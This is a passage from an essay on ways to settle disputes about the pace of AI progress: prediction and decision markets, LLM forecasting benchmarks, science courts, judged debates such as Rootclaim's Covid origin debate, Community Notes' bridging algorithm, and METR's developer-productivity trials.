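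The passage of time could explain this apparent growth in scepticism. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance that such a system would appear by the end of that December, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. None appeared by December. Someone who learned only that would rule out the first 25% of the distribution and take the median of the rest, which is the original 62.5% point. If the probability is spread evenly between May 2027 and May 2030, that point falls in November 2028. The community's median in July 2026 was August 2028, so a year of progress in AI seems to have had little net effect on the forecast.

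A wide forecast can also support both sides. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from November 2027 to December 2041. People who want a pause can cite the 25% chance of general AI by late 2027, while people who see no hurry can cite the 25% chance that it will come after 2041.

A play-money copy of the question on Manifold, also called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gave 2036, but it had attracted only 23 traders. It also showed the average date, whereas Metaculus shows the median. A few people who expect general AI in the 2080s can raise an average a lot while barely changing the median.

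Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do as well at predicting when general AI will arrive. Those who predicted hardware prices well would have some of the knowledge they need, but Metaculus itself has cautioned that this knowledge might not be enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similar conclusion about events without precedent. Forecasters can build a track record on many contracts that resolve quickly, such as those on next month's model releases, but not on the arrival of general AI, which will happen once, if at all.

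### Money tied up for years

Suppose a contract will pay $1 in six years, in October 2032, if general AI exists then. A trader who is certain that it will exist still won't pay 85 cents for the contract if she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, because $1 in six years is worth only about 79 cents to her today.

People who are certain that the event won't happen have the same problem. If a "yes" share costs 15 cents, a "no" share costs 85 cents, and waiting six years for $1 earns them less than 3% a year. They will buy "no" shares only when "yes" costs more than 21 cents, so a "yes" price of 15 or 20 cents could persist even if every trader thought the event was impossible. For the same reason, a "yes" price far above 79 cents is hard to sustain. Prices in long-term markets therefore drift towards the middle, which makes unlikely disasters look too likely and nearly certain events look doubtful.

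Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025, partly to solve this problem. Long contracts opened since then have not had time to resolve, so Maresca tested the idea on simulated markets in which language models traded. Lengthening the contract from four days to two years reduced accuracy but added a bias of only about 0.7 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that earlier research found in real markets. Paying interest raised the share of their wealth that the models put into the two-year market from 17% to 62% and restored about 83% of the lost accuracy.

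Language models may be more patient and rational than people, so the real bias could be larger. Interest also does not always compensate traders for tying up their money. The exchanges pay it on the current value of a position, so a trader whose shares fall from 50 cents to 25 earns half as much interest while she waits, even if her prediction proves correct. And the rate on a savings account will not attract someone who could buy shares in an AI company instead.

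Most markets have few traders. Half of the Kalshi contracts that Le examined had 47 trades or fewer over their whole life. About 15% of the volume came from just 0.15% of all trades.

### Disagreements about the answer

A prediction market with plenty of money in it can still fail if its rules don't name the source that will settle it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting by language models, had to drop a Kalshi event called "What will be the top AI model this month?" One contract would pay out if a certain version of Claude Opus 4.6 was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on 30 April 2026, but its rule didn't name the organisation whose ranking counted. Several organisations publish rankings of AI models, and they often disagree, so a trader had to predict which ranking Kalshi would use as well as which model would be best.

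Some questions can't be resolved from a published ranking and need someone's judgement. The creator of one Manifold market, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, promised that if nobody had tried this properly by the deadline, he would resolve it to his own estimate of the chance that it could have been done. He also promised not to trade. This is an honest way to handle missing evidence and works well enough for play money, but it means traders are partly forecasting his opinion.

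Theorists have proposed markets for questions whose answers nobody can check, which would resolve by comparing participants' reports. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets reward honesty only if the participants have a *common prior*, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had seen the same evidence. There is no reason to expect such a market to work for people who disagree about what counts as evidence, as the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did.

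### Trading by company insiders

An AI company's employees know the most about its next model. OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Unusual Whales relied on signs such as the age of each account and the size of its bets, so some of those traders may just have been lucky.

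Prosecutors have gone further in a case at Google by charging an engineer. AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) reports their allegation that he looked up which people would lead Google's list of search trends, bet on them before the company published it, and changed his bets as the internal data changed. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing, in the words of Slashdot's headline, that he was "just gambling" (*Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

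If the allegation is true, his trades made the prices more accurate, which is the purpose of a prediction market. Most of this accuracy seems to come from informed traders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which 3.14% were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The study identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on private information. Regulators and rival companies that watch the market on a release date can learn something the company hasn't announced.

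Insiders win money from other traders, who will stop trading if they expect to lose to insiders. An insider may also be able to influence the outcome. Of the documented insider cases, 87.5% involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date, which is the usual form for a question about a model release. An employee who has bet that a model will come out by June has a reason to oppose a delay for safety testing. Polymarket now forbids trading by anyone who has confidential information or could influence the outcome, though pseudonyms make this rule hard to enforce.

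Even an accurate price gives an opponent very little information. As *Evidence Markets* (2026) points out, a price shows what traders believe but not why. If an AI sceptic sees the chance of an early release jump from 40% to 70%, she can't tell whether an engineer saw an impressive result or a rich enthusiast bet too much, and neither would give her a reason to change her view of how fast AI is improving. The paper proposes a market that would pay people for evidence as well as forecasts, but treats verifying that evidence as an unsolved problem.

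### What a market would say about a pause

People who argue about pace want to know what a policy would do. Hanson proposed *decision markets* for such questions. Traders in one market would estimate the chance of a catastrophe if governments pause AI development, and traders in another would estimate the chance if they don't. After governments decide, the market on the rejected option closes and its traders get their money back. Governing by such markets is called *futarchy*, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses it as an alternative to voting.

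These markets can mislead even when every trader is well informed and honest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is in a dangerous state. Officials can partly tell which state it is in, so they pause AI development in 80% of dangerous states and 10% of safe ones. In a dangerous state, a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15%. In a safe state, the chance is 1% with or without a pause.

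| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this decision | 24% | 76% |
| Chance that the state is dangerous, given the decision | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| Chance of catastrophe, which the market shows | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if governments always did this | 3.8% | 6.8% |

A pause would cut the risk from 6.8% to 3.8%, but market prices make it look four times as dangerous as continuing. The traders are not mistaken, because a pause is most likely when officials have seen something alarming, which makes it evidence that AI is more dangerous. Similarly, more people die in hospitals than in hotels because hospital patients are already sick, but sick people are still right to go to hospitals. The 2023 collaboration's forecasts about an enforced pause were hard to interpret for the same reason.

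One remedy is to decide whether to pause by tossing a coin. Traders could then infer nothing about the danger from the decision, and the markets would show 3.8% with a pause and 6.8% without. Officials could use the coin in a small share of cases, but then the contracts should pay out only in those cases. If officials tossed a coin 10% of the time and the contracts always paid out, the markets would show about 9.1% with a pause and 2.8% without, almost as misleading as before.

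A legislature would probably not decide the future of the AI industry at random, but it might agree to choose at random which new models get an extra month of outside testing. Traders in a prediction market could forecast how much difference the extra month makes.

Another remedy is to run separate markets for each level of danger. The market for dangerous states would show 15% with a pause and 30% without, and the market for safe states would show 1% for both. But both sides would have to agree on how to measure danger, which would revive much of the original dispute. The distortion also disappears if officials publish everything they know before trading ends, because traders then learn nothing new from the decision. AI companies would probably object, since much of the relevant information belongs to them.

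Traders also have an incentive to lie if the option with the better price automatically wins. Suppose two policies have prices of 50% and 30% for a good outcome, and one trader knows that the true chances are 50% and 45%. If she corrects the lower price to 45%, that policy still loses, its market closes and she earns nothing. If she pushes it to 51%, that policy wins. Under Hanson's rule with *b* at 100, her expected profit is then about $4.26, even though she has steered the government to the worse policy. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites a proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that some decision markets always allow this kind of manipulation.

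*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution that also uses randomness. The policy with the best price usually wins, but every policy has some chance of being chosen. The market adjusts payments for that chance, which makes honest forecasts the most profitable.

Even a perfect decision market would need someone to choose what it forecasts. If it forecast only the risk of catastrophe, its results would support a pause that delayed cures for decades in return for a tiny reduction in risk. And since nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, a real market would have to forecast a lesser event, such as an AI incident that causes a certain amount of damage.

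### Language models as forecasters

People who distrust the other side's experts might still accept forecasts from a machine with a good record. The Forecasting Research Institute has been building such records with a test called ForecastBench. Every two weeks, it gives language models 500 questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and a program uses public data to generate the rest, including questions such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month.

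In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a score of 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. Many models had overtaken the general public. A linear extrapolation of the trend suggested that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

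GPT-4.5 earned part of its score by copying market prices. In one version of the test, the models could see the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Copying prices is a good way to make accurate forecasts, but a model that does so is useless as an independent check on the market.

Superforecasters have other doubts about the test. According to Good Judgment, when the institute surveyed forecasters in early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected, but many superforecasters thought this would mean little. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the models have answered different questions since then. Many of the questions are about data such as weather and share prices, which gives computers an advantage. The institute also tests many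 models, and one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". On the questions taken from markets and forecasting sites, superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the best AI entrant.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, a bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. This put it in the top 3%, but many of those people answered only a few questions. Against the 54 who took part most, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle. Metaculus separately compared a team of its best forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments up to mid-2025, and the people won every time.

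Those bots had to forecast a wide range of events, and they do poorly on some types of question. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* left out all contracts on whether a public figure would mention a particular thing, because language models had done much worse on them. Questions about pace often depend on what a few people decide, such as whether Anthropic will extend its delay.

A sceptic might also ask whether a model built by Anthropic or OpenAI can give unbiased forecasts about those companies. Using models from several companies would help only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of correlated errors, compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The questions go back to 2019, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would make the errors harder to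 interpret. A fairer test for the dispute over pace would use new questions about AI. Each camp would write half of them, and both would agree on the models and the instructions before anyone saw a forecast.

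## Science courts, judged debates and Community Notes

In a court or a debate, unlike in a prediction market, people explain their reasons in front of an opponent who can challenge those reasons, and someone then decides who is right. The decision is useful only if it is *truth-tracking*, meaning it would have been different if the facts had been different. If a judge would call AI dangerous regardless of the evidence, the decision is not truth-tracking, even if AI turns out to be dangerous.

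### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when people should trust a majority more than any one of its members. His *jury theorem* assumes that a question has one right answer and that judges vote independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, adding judges makes a correct majority more likely, and a large enough panel is almost never wrong.

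Suppose there are 11 judges and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(correct majority) = sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k) ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. With 101 such judges, the probability of a correct majority rises to about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, 11 of them reach a correct majority about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

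The theorem also assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, which people who read the same research rarely do. Suppose that in a quarter of cases a misleading study has convinced most of the profession, so each judge is right only 30% of the time. In the other cases each is right 70% of the time. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but 11 judges now reach a correct majority only about 71% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 75%, because a very large panel would almost always be wrong in the cases with a misleading study.

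A few judges with different backgrounds can be more useful than many judges with the same background. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had links to the effective altruism movement, so a vote among them would have combined fewer independent judgements than there were voters.

### A court for scientific facts

Politicians often have to make technical decisions while scientists contradict each other in public. In the 1960s the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz began arguing for an institution to settle the scientific part of such disputes, and in 1976 a presidential task force he led proposed testing what became known as the *science court*.

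Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) also describes the design of a science court. Experts on each side would argue their case before a panel of impartial scientists and cross-examine each other. The judges would come from neighbouring fields, so they could follow the argument without having taken part in it. They would then rule on the disputed statements of fact. The ruling would have no legal force, and Kantrowitz insisted that the court not recommend policy.

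In the terms of the jury theorem, cross-examination should make each judge more likely to be right, and drawing judges from other fields should reduce the errors they share with the witnesses. Neutral arbiters in adversarial collaborations have a similar role, but they help run new experiments, while a science court would rule on existing evidence.

Minnesota came close to holding a science court over a high-voltage power line. In 1973 two electric utilities announced the line, which would cross the west of the state. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the utilities proposed running it diagonally across farmers' fields. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) recounts how the farmers fought it at government hearings and in the courts.

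Governor Rudy Perpich's staff thought the dispute was about three questions: how much the farmers were paid, whether the utilities had followed the law, and whether the power line endangered health. They considered the first two a matter for the courts and the legislature. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

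The utilities wanted the court to cover only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, and whether the utilities should be able to take land at all. They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of scientists, presumably because they could vote him out. Perpich refused both requests in 1978, and the court never met. The protests continued, and The Harvard Crimson's *The Battle for the West* (1979) quotes a campaigner who said that seven of the line's towers had "gone down".

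Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the farmers and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers were angry about losing their land without their consent, for a social need they doubted existed. They had talked about health partly because the official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave them few other ways to object. Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader forum. Kantrowitz replied that a science court could look into all of the farmers' issues as long as it ruled only on their factual basis and stayed out of "considerations of values or of competing life styles".

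His reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the criticism, because choosing which facts to examine favours somebody. Whether the line was safe didn't depend on anyone's politics, but a finding that it was safe would have helped the utilities in a dispute about something else. The judges would also have had to decide how much evidence of safety was enough, which depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. People who object that a few AI companies are taking risks on everybody's behalf without asking have much the same complaint as the farmers, and a court that ruled only on the size of the risk wouldn't address it.

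The method worked better where the participants already wanted the same thing. In spring 1977 the Department of Energy used a similar procedure to compare 11 unconventional designs for fusion reactors. Advocates, usually scientists who had helped develop the design, defended it, appointed critics attacked it, and a separate panel scored it on its physics, its technology and how desirable the finished reactor would be. James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised the reviews, complained that some critics had not taken the job seriously. But he also saw critics, unlike lawyers in a courtroom, accept a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence.

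Kantrowitz thought the department had succeeded because it had the power to impose the procedure, which the governor lacked. The subject probably mattered too, since all of the fusion scientists wanted a working reactor and none of them faced having one built on their land.

The threat of a science court may also be useful. In early 1977 the editor of a leading cancer journal proposed one to decide when women should have routine X-ray screening for breast cancer. By his account, the possibility was enough to make the medical societies agree on guidelines.

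### A $100,000 debate on the origin of Covid

The fullest recent trial of a judged debate took up a purely factual question, whether Covid came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. Scott Alexander describes it at length in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which tries to settle disputed questions by estimating numerically how strongly each piece of evidence favours each explanation. He had offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never taken part in a debate, accepted, although the stake was a large part of what he owned.

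The two men advertised for judges online and agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who knew about modelling viruses. They paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. Each side argued for an hour and a half per session and then took questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf on genetics.

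Rootclaim's standard rules require each judge to write down a verdict without consulting the other. If the judges disagree, the debaters split the pool. Miller expected a fair judge to side with him 80% of the time, so he put his chance of losing both votes at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The 4% figure holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent, as in Condorcet's theorem. If the judges always voted the same way, his chance of losing would be 20%.

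Both judges decided that the virus had come from an animal. Van Treuren explained his decision in 10,000 words and Stansifer in 30,000.

Much of the argument was about the Huanan seafood market, where a vendor became the first officially confirmed case. The next four cases were also linked to the market, as were half of the first 40. Miller argued that a virus leaked from a laboratory would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing up there first, because about one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there. Wilf replied that the market was crowded and that other seafood markets had also had early clusters. He put the chance of the virus showing up there first at 1% or more after a leak, and probably less than 3% if it came from an animal. Wilf's estimates give a likelihood ratio of no more than about 3 in favour of an animal origin, whereas Miller's figure could make it thousands.

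Everyone who tried to combine all the evidence got a different answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* lists the results, converted to rounded odds in the table.

| Who made the estimate | Odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Van Treuren, judge | 300 to 1 for an animal |
| Stansifer, judge | 1,300 to 1 for an animal |
| Daniel Filan, a viewer | 25 to 1 for an animal |
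| Alexander | 16 to 1 for an animal |

Miller gave odds with 21 digits, but later said he had only been mocking Wilf's method. The judges did not trust such calculations much either. Stansifer doubted that his own calculation was an appropriate way to answer the question, and said he had tried it because that seemed fair after criticising Rootclaim's at length.

Losing the money did not change Wilf's mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its estimate of the probability of a laboratory origin, and its site still gives 94%. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the loss on how the judges had combined the two sides' numbers. Rootclaim had moderated its figures to allow for its own possible mistakes. For example, it gave one feature of the virus a 1 in 20 chance of evolving naturally, when Wilf thought he could have argued for one in a million. Miller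 had made no such allowance, and Wilf thought the judges had taken something like an average of the two sides' figures. But both judges said that their verdicts were not based on the calculations.

The audience's views shifted much more. Alexander began close to 50–50 and ended at 90–10 in favour of an animal origin, and at least two other viewers wrote that they had gone from around 70% for a laboratory origin to less than 10%. Traders on Manifold first gave the laboratory side a 70% chance of winning, then turned against it as the recordings came out, though hints from the debaters' behaviour may have influenced the later prices. People who watch 15 hours of debate about virology are unusual, but they are a good audience for a technical dispute.

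It is harder to say whether they moved in the right direction, because nobody has established where the virus came from. Superforecasters who studied the question at about the same time put the odds at 75–25 in favour of an animal origin. They listed the debate among the ten sources they found most interesting, so their forecast was not fully independent of it. The argument continued after the verdict, and Weissman still disputes Alexander's reasoning in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

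Miller may have won partly because he was the better debater. He seemed to remember every study he had read and had slides ready for almost any objection. Wilf, his opponent, said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. The vote might have been closer if a more diligent person had argued for a laboratory origin, even though the virus's actual origin would have been the same.

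Rootclaim has since changed the format to make memory and quick thinking count for less. The debaters now argue in a shared document for about a month, and the judges comment throughout. The word limit falls by 30% each round, from 10,000 to 7,000 to 4,900, so neither side can win by writing more than the other can answer. A live debate follows, but the debaters may use only information already in the document unless a judge asks for more or both sides agree.

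Judged debates need suitable judges, and for some questions there are none. Wilf also agreed to debate the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch, and a year later they were still arguing about who should judge. Alexander thinks debates like these work only when plenty of intelligent people are undecided. In a debate about whether the earth is flat, for example, any competent judge would already have an opinion, and anyone undecided would be too strange to trust.

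Neutral judges may be hard to find on whether AI will destroy humanity, because many of the people who know enough to judge have already signed a letter about it or published a probability. It should be much easier to find two statisticians with no view on whether METR's figure of 1.9 measures a real acceleration at Anthropic. They could rule on that in a month if Anthropic let them see the evidence.

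### Audience votes on AI

Public debates about AI have mostly let the audience decide. One debate, at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June 2023, was on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke in favour, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against.

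Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Global Nerdy reported that the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, won because they gained 4% of the vote, though a clear majority still agreed with Tegmark and Bengio. In such debates, the winner is the side whose share of the vote rises the most, so a side can win even if most of the audience still thinks it is wrong.

A four-point change could mean that one person in 25 changed sides, or that many people moved in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The side that starts with two-thirds of the audience also has fewer people left to persuade. Viewers also came away with opposite impressions of the same speeches. The post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* expressed surprise at the result, and a commenter who thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points was just as surprised by the post.

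Opinions shifted much more among the 900 people who heard a debate about whether the truth will survive AI, described in The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*. At the start, 68% thought it would. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the writer Nicholas Carr argued that it would not, and persuaded 23% of the audience to switch. No evidence about the future of truth can have emerged in one evening, so the audience must have been responding to the arguments or the speakers. Such a quick shift suggests that many who switched had not held their first opinion very firmly.

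Before a debate in British Columbia on whether AI will enhance or diminish the human experience, about 40% of the audience chose "enhance", 18% chose "diminish", and the rest were unsure, according to Castanet's *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience*. An audience with that many unsure members is easier to sway than one in which two-thirds have taken a side. Organisers who report only the swing make the two audiences look comparable.

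Online votes are even weaker evidence. In November 2026 Open to Debate asked people to vote after listening to *Should We Trust Agentic AI With Our Secrets?*, a debate on whether to trust AI agents with personal information. Anyone could vote, including people who had never intended to change their minds, and a single vote at the end cannot show whose views changed.

These audiences had less reason and less opportunity to get the answer right than the Covid judges did. They did not have to explain their votes, could not check a claim overnight, and risked nothing by being wrong. The motions were also too vague for anyone to rule on later. "Poses an existential threat" could mean a 1% or a 50% chance of extinction, and LeCun might have been arguing about the first while Tegmark was defending the second.

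### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on users instead of judges and debaters. Users write short notes to add context to misleading or disputed posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then publishes the notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, a method called *bridging-based ranking*.

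The method comes from *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name. A program predicts every rating with one equation:

Predicted rating = constant + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The constant is how favourably people rate notes in general. Leniency accounts for raters who call nearly everything helpful. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. Note quality is the approval left after the program accounts for the other terms. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains that a note can score highly on quality only if raters with very different viewpoints agree that it is helpful.

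The program estimates raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being told who is on the left or the right. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note counts as helpful if its quality is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if its quality is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings and stay hidden.

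Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes, giving each a 1 if they find it helpful and a 0 if they don't. Ninety of them belong to camp A and have a viewpoint of −1. The other ten belong to camp B and have a viewpoint of +1. The constant is 0.4.

| | Note liked only by camp A | Note liked by both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A's approval | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Camp B's approval | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
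| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note quality | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Published |

For the first note, the equation predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for camp A and 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for camp B, which matches their votes exactly. For the second note, it predicts 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for everyone. A simple majority vote would have treated the two notes the same way.

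The real calculation also penalises large values, which the example ignores. The penalty on note quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the program attributes approval to shared politics when it can. Penalties also pull the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). This protects readers from a note that only three friends have rated, but a good note has to wait for enough raters from both camps while people keep sharing the post. Half of the notes in the data that *Birdwatch* used had four ratings or fewer.

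### What agreement across camps can and can't show

Approval from both camps is good evidence that a note is true, because the camps are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose that, among notes supporting camp A's views, most of camp A approves 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, while most of camp B, which dislikes them all, approves 50% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Camp A's approval alone gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, in favour of a note being true. If the camps make their mistakes independently, both approve 45% of the true notes and 3% of the false ones, so approval from both gives a ratio of 15.

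The drawback is that 55% of the true notes never appear. These will often be the ones that matter most in a political argument, since people will be reluctant to rate a note helpful if it is awkward for their side. Anyone who reads only the published notes would get a fairly reliable but very incomplete picture.

How the camps are defined also matters. The published system puts everyone on a single line, partly to stop the program from finding patterns in noise, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) notes. *Two Fault Lines* fitted a version with two lines to ratings that X released in June 2026. A second line could make a real difference on AI, because a program that has learned to separate left from right might put researchers who worry about uncontrollable systems in the same camp as those who worry about present harms. A note that supporters of both main political parties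 liked could then pass even if every researcher in one of those two groups considered it false.

The basic equation also gives every rater equal weight, including the careless ones. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the ratings determine not only which notes people see but also which contributors shape public discussion. A contributor who wants to be published might learn to write what both sides will tolerate.

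Community Notes already applies to claims about AI on X, since people can attach notes to any disputed post. It works best for claims that someone can look up, such as a benchmark score or a quotation from a chief executive. The same equation could rank policy proposals, but a high score would only show that a proposal was widely acceptable. People from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* did something similar by hand in their joint essay, keeping only the points that both camps would sign and so leaving out the question of pace. Citizens' assemblies also look for common ground, but their members discuss the evidence together before they vote.

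Two opposing camps can also make the same mistake. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed sharply about the danger from AI, but both groups thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did. Both would probably have approved a Community Note that dismissed a prediction of gold by that date as hype.

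## METR's measurements of AI capability and of developer productivity

When both sides of a dispute make the same mistake, as they did about the olympiad, someone has to take measurements. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, has done most of this work on the pace of AI development. On some days the whole tech world seems fixated on the latest update to one of its graphs, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). People who expect rapid progress and people who doubt it both cite METR, though usually different results.

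### Money and access

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading ones. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

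METR gets extensive free use of the companies' models and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have asked how METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs Anthropic's help. The article also notes how closely connected people in the field are. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who made the olympiad bet with Yudkowsky and now sits on OpenAI's board. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

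METR also says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI. Yet its best-known experiment made AI look less powerful, which a sceptic might not expect from an organisation with that view.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Many earlier studies of AI and programming used artificial exercises or counted how much code people produced. AI can inflate that count by writing longer code that does the same job. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by timing real work that the developers had defined in advance.

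METR recruited 16 programmers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years. Each listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported their own times, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

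The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues calculated:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the analysis corrected for this. The table applies each forecast, and the result, to a task that takes two hours without AI.

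| | Change in time | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

The experts could earn up to $50 or $100 each for an accurate answer. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they were wrong about AI, even after many hours of using it.

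Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects so well that it had little to add, the projects were very large, the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done. Six other explanations, including cheating and outdated models, looked unlikely. The researchers caution against concluding that AI slows most programmers down, because someone starting a small new project might well work faster with it.

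The result was useful to sceptics, and Fortune presented it as a challenge to the "dominant narrative" that AI makes workplaces more efficient. But people in the other camp accepted it too, including the *AI 2027* team when they graded their own forecasts. One member of that team, Eli Lifland, had commented on the experiment before publication, as had Ernest Davis, who has written with Gary Marcus about flaws in METR's other work. People from both camps therefore had a chance to object in advance, though this fell far short of an adversarial collaboration.

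### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results the following February and said they were unreliable. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

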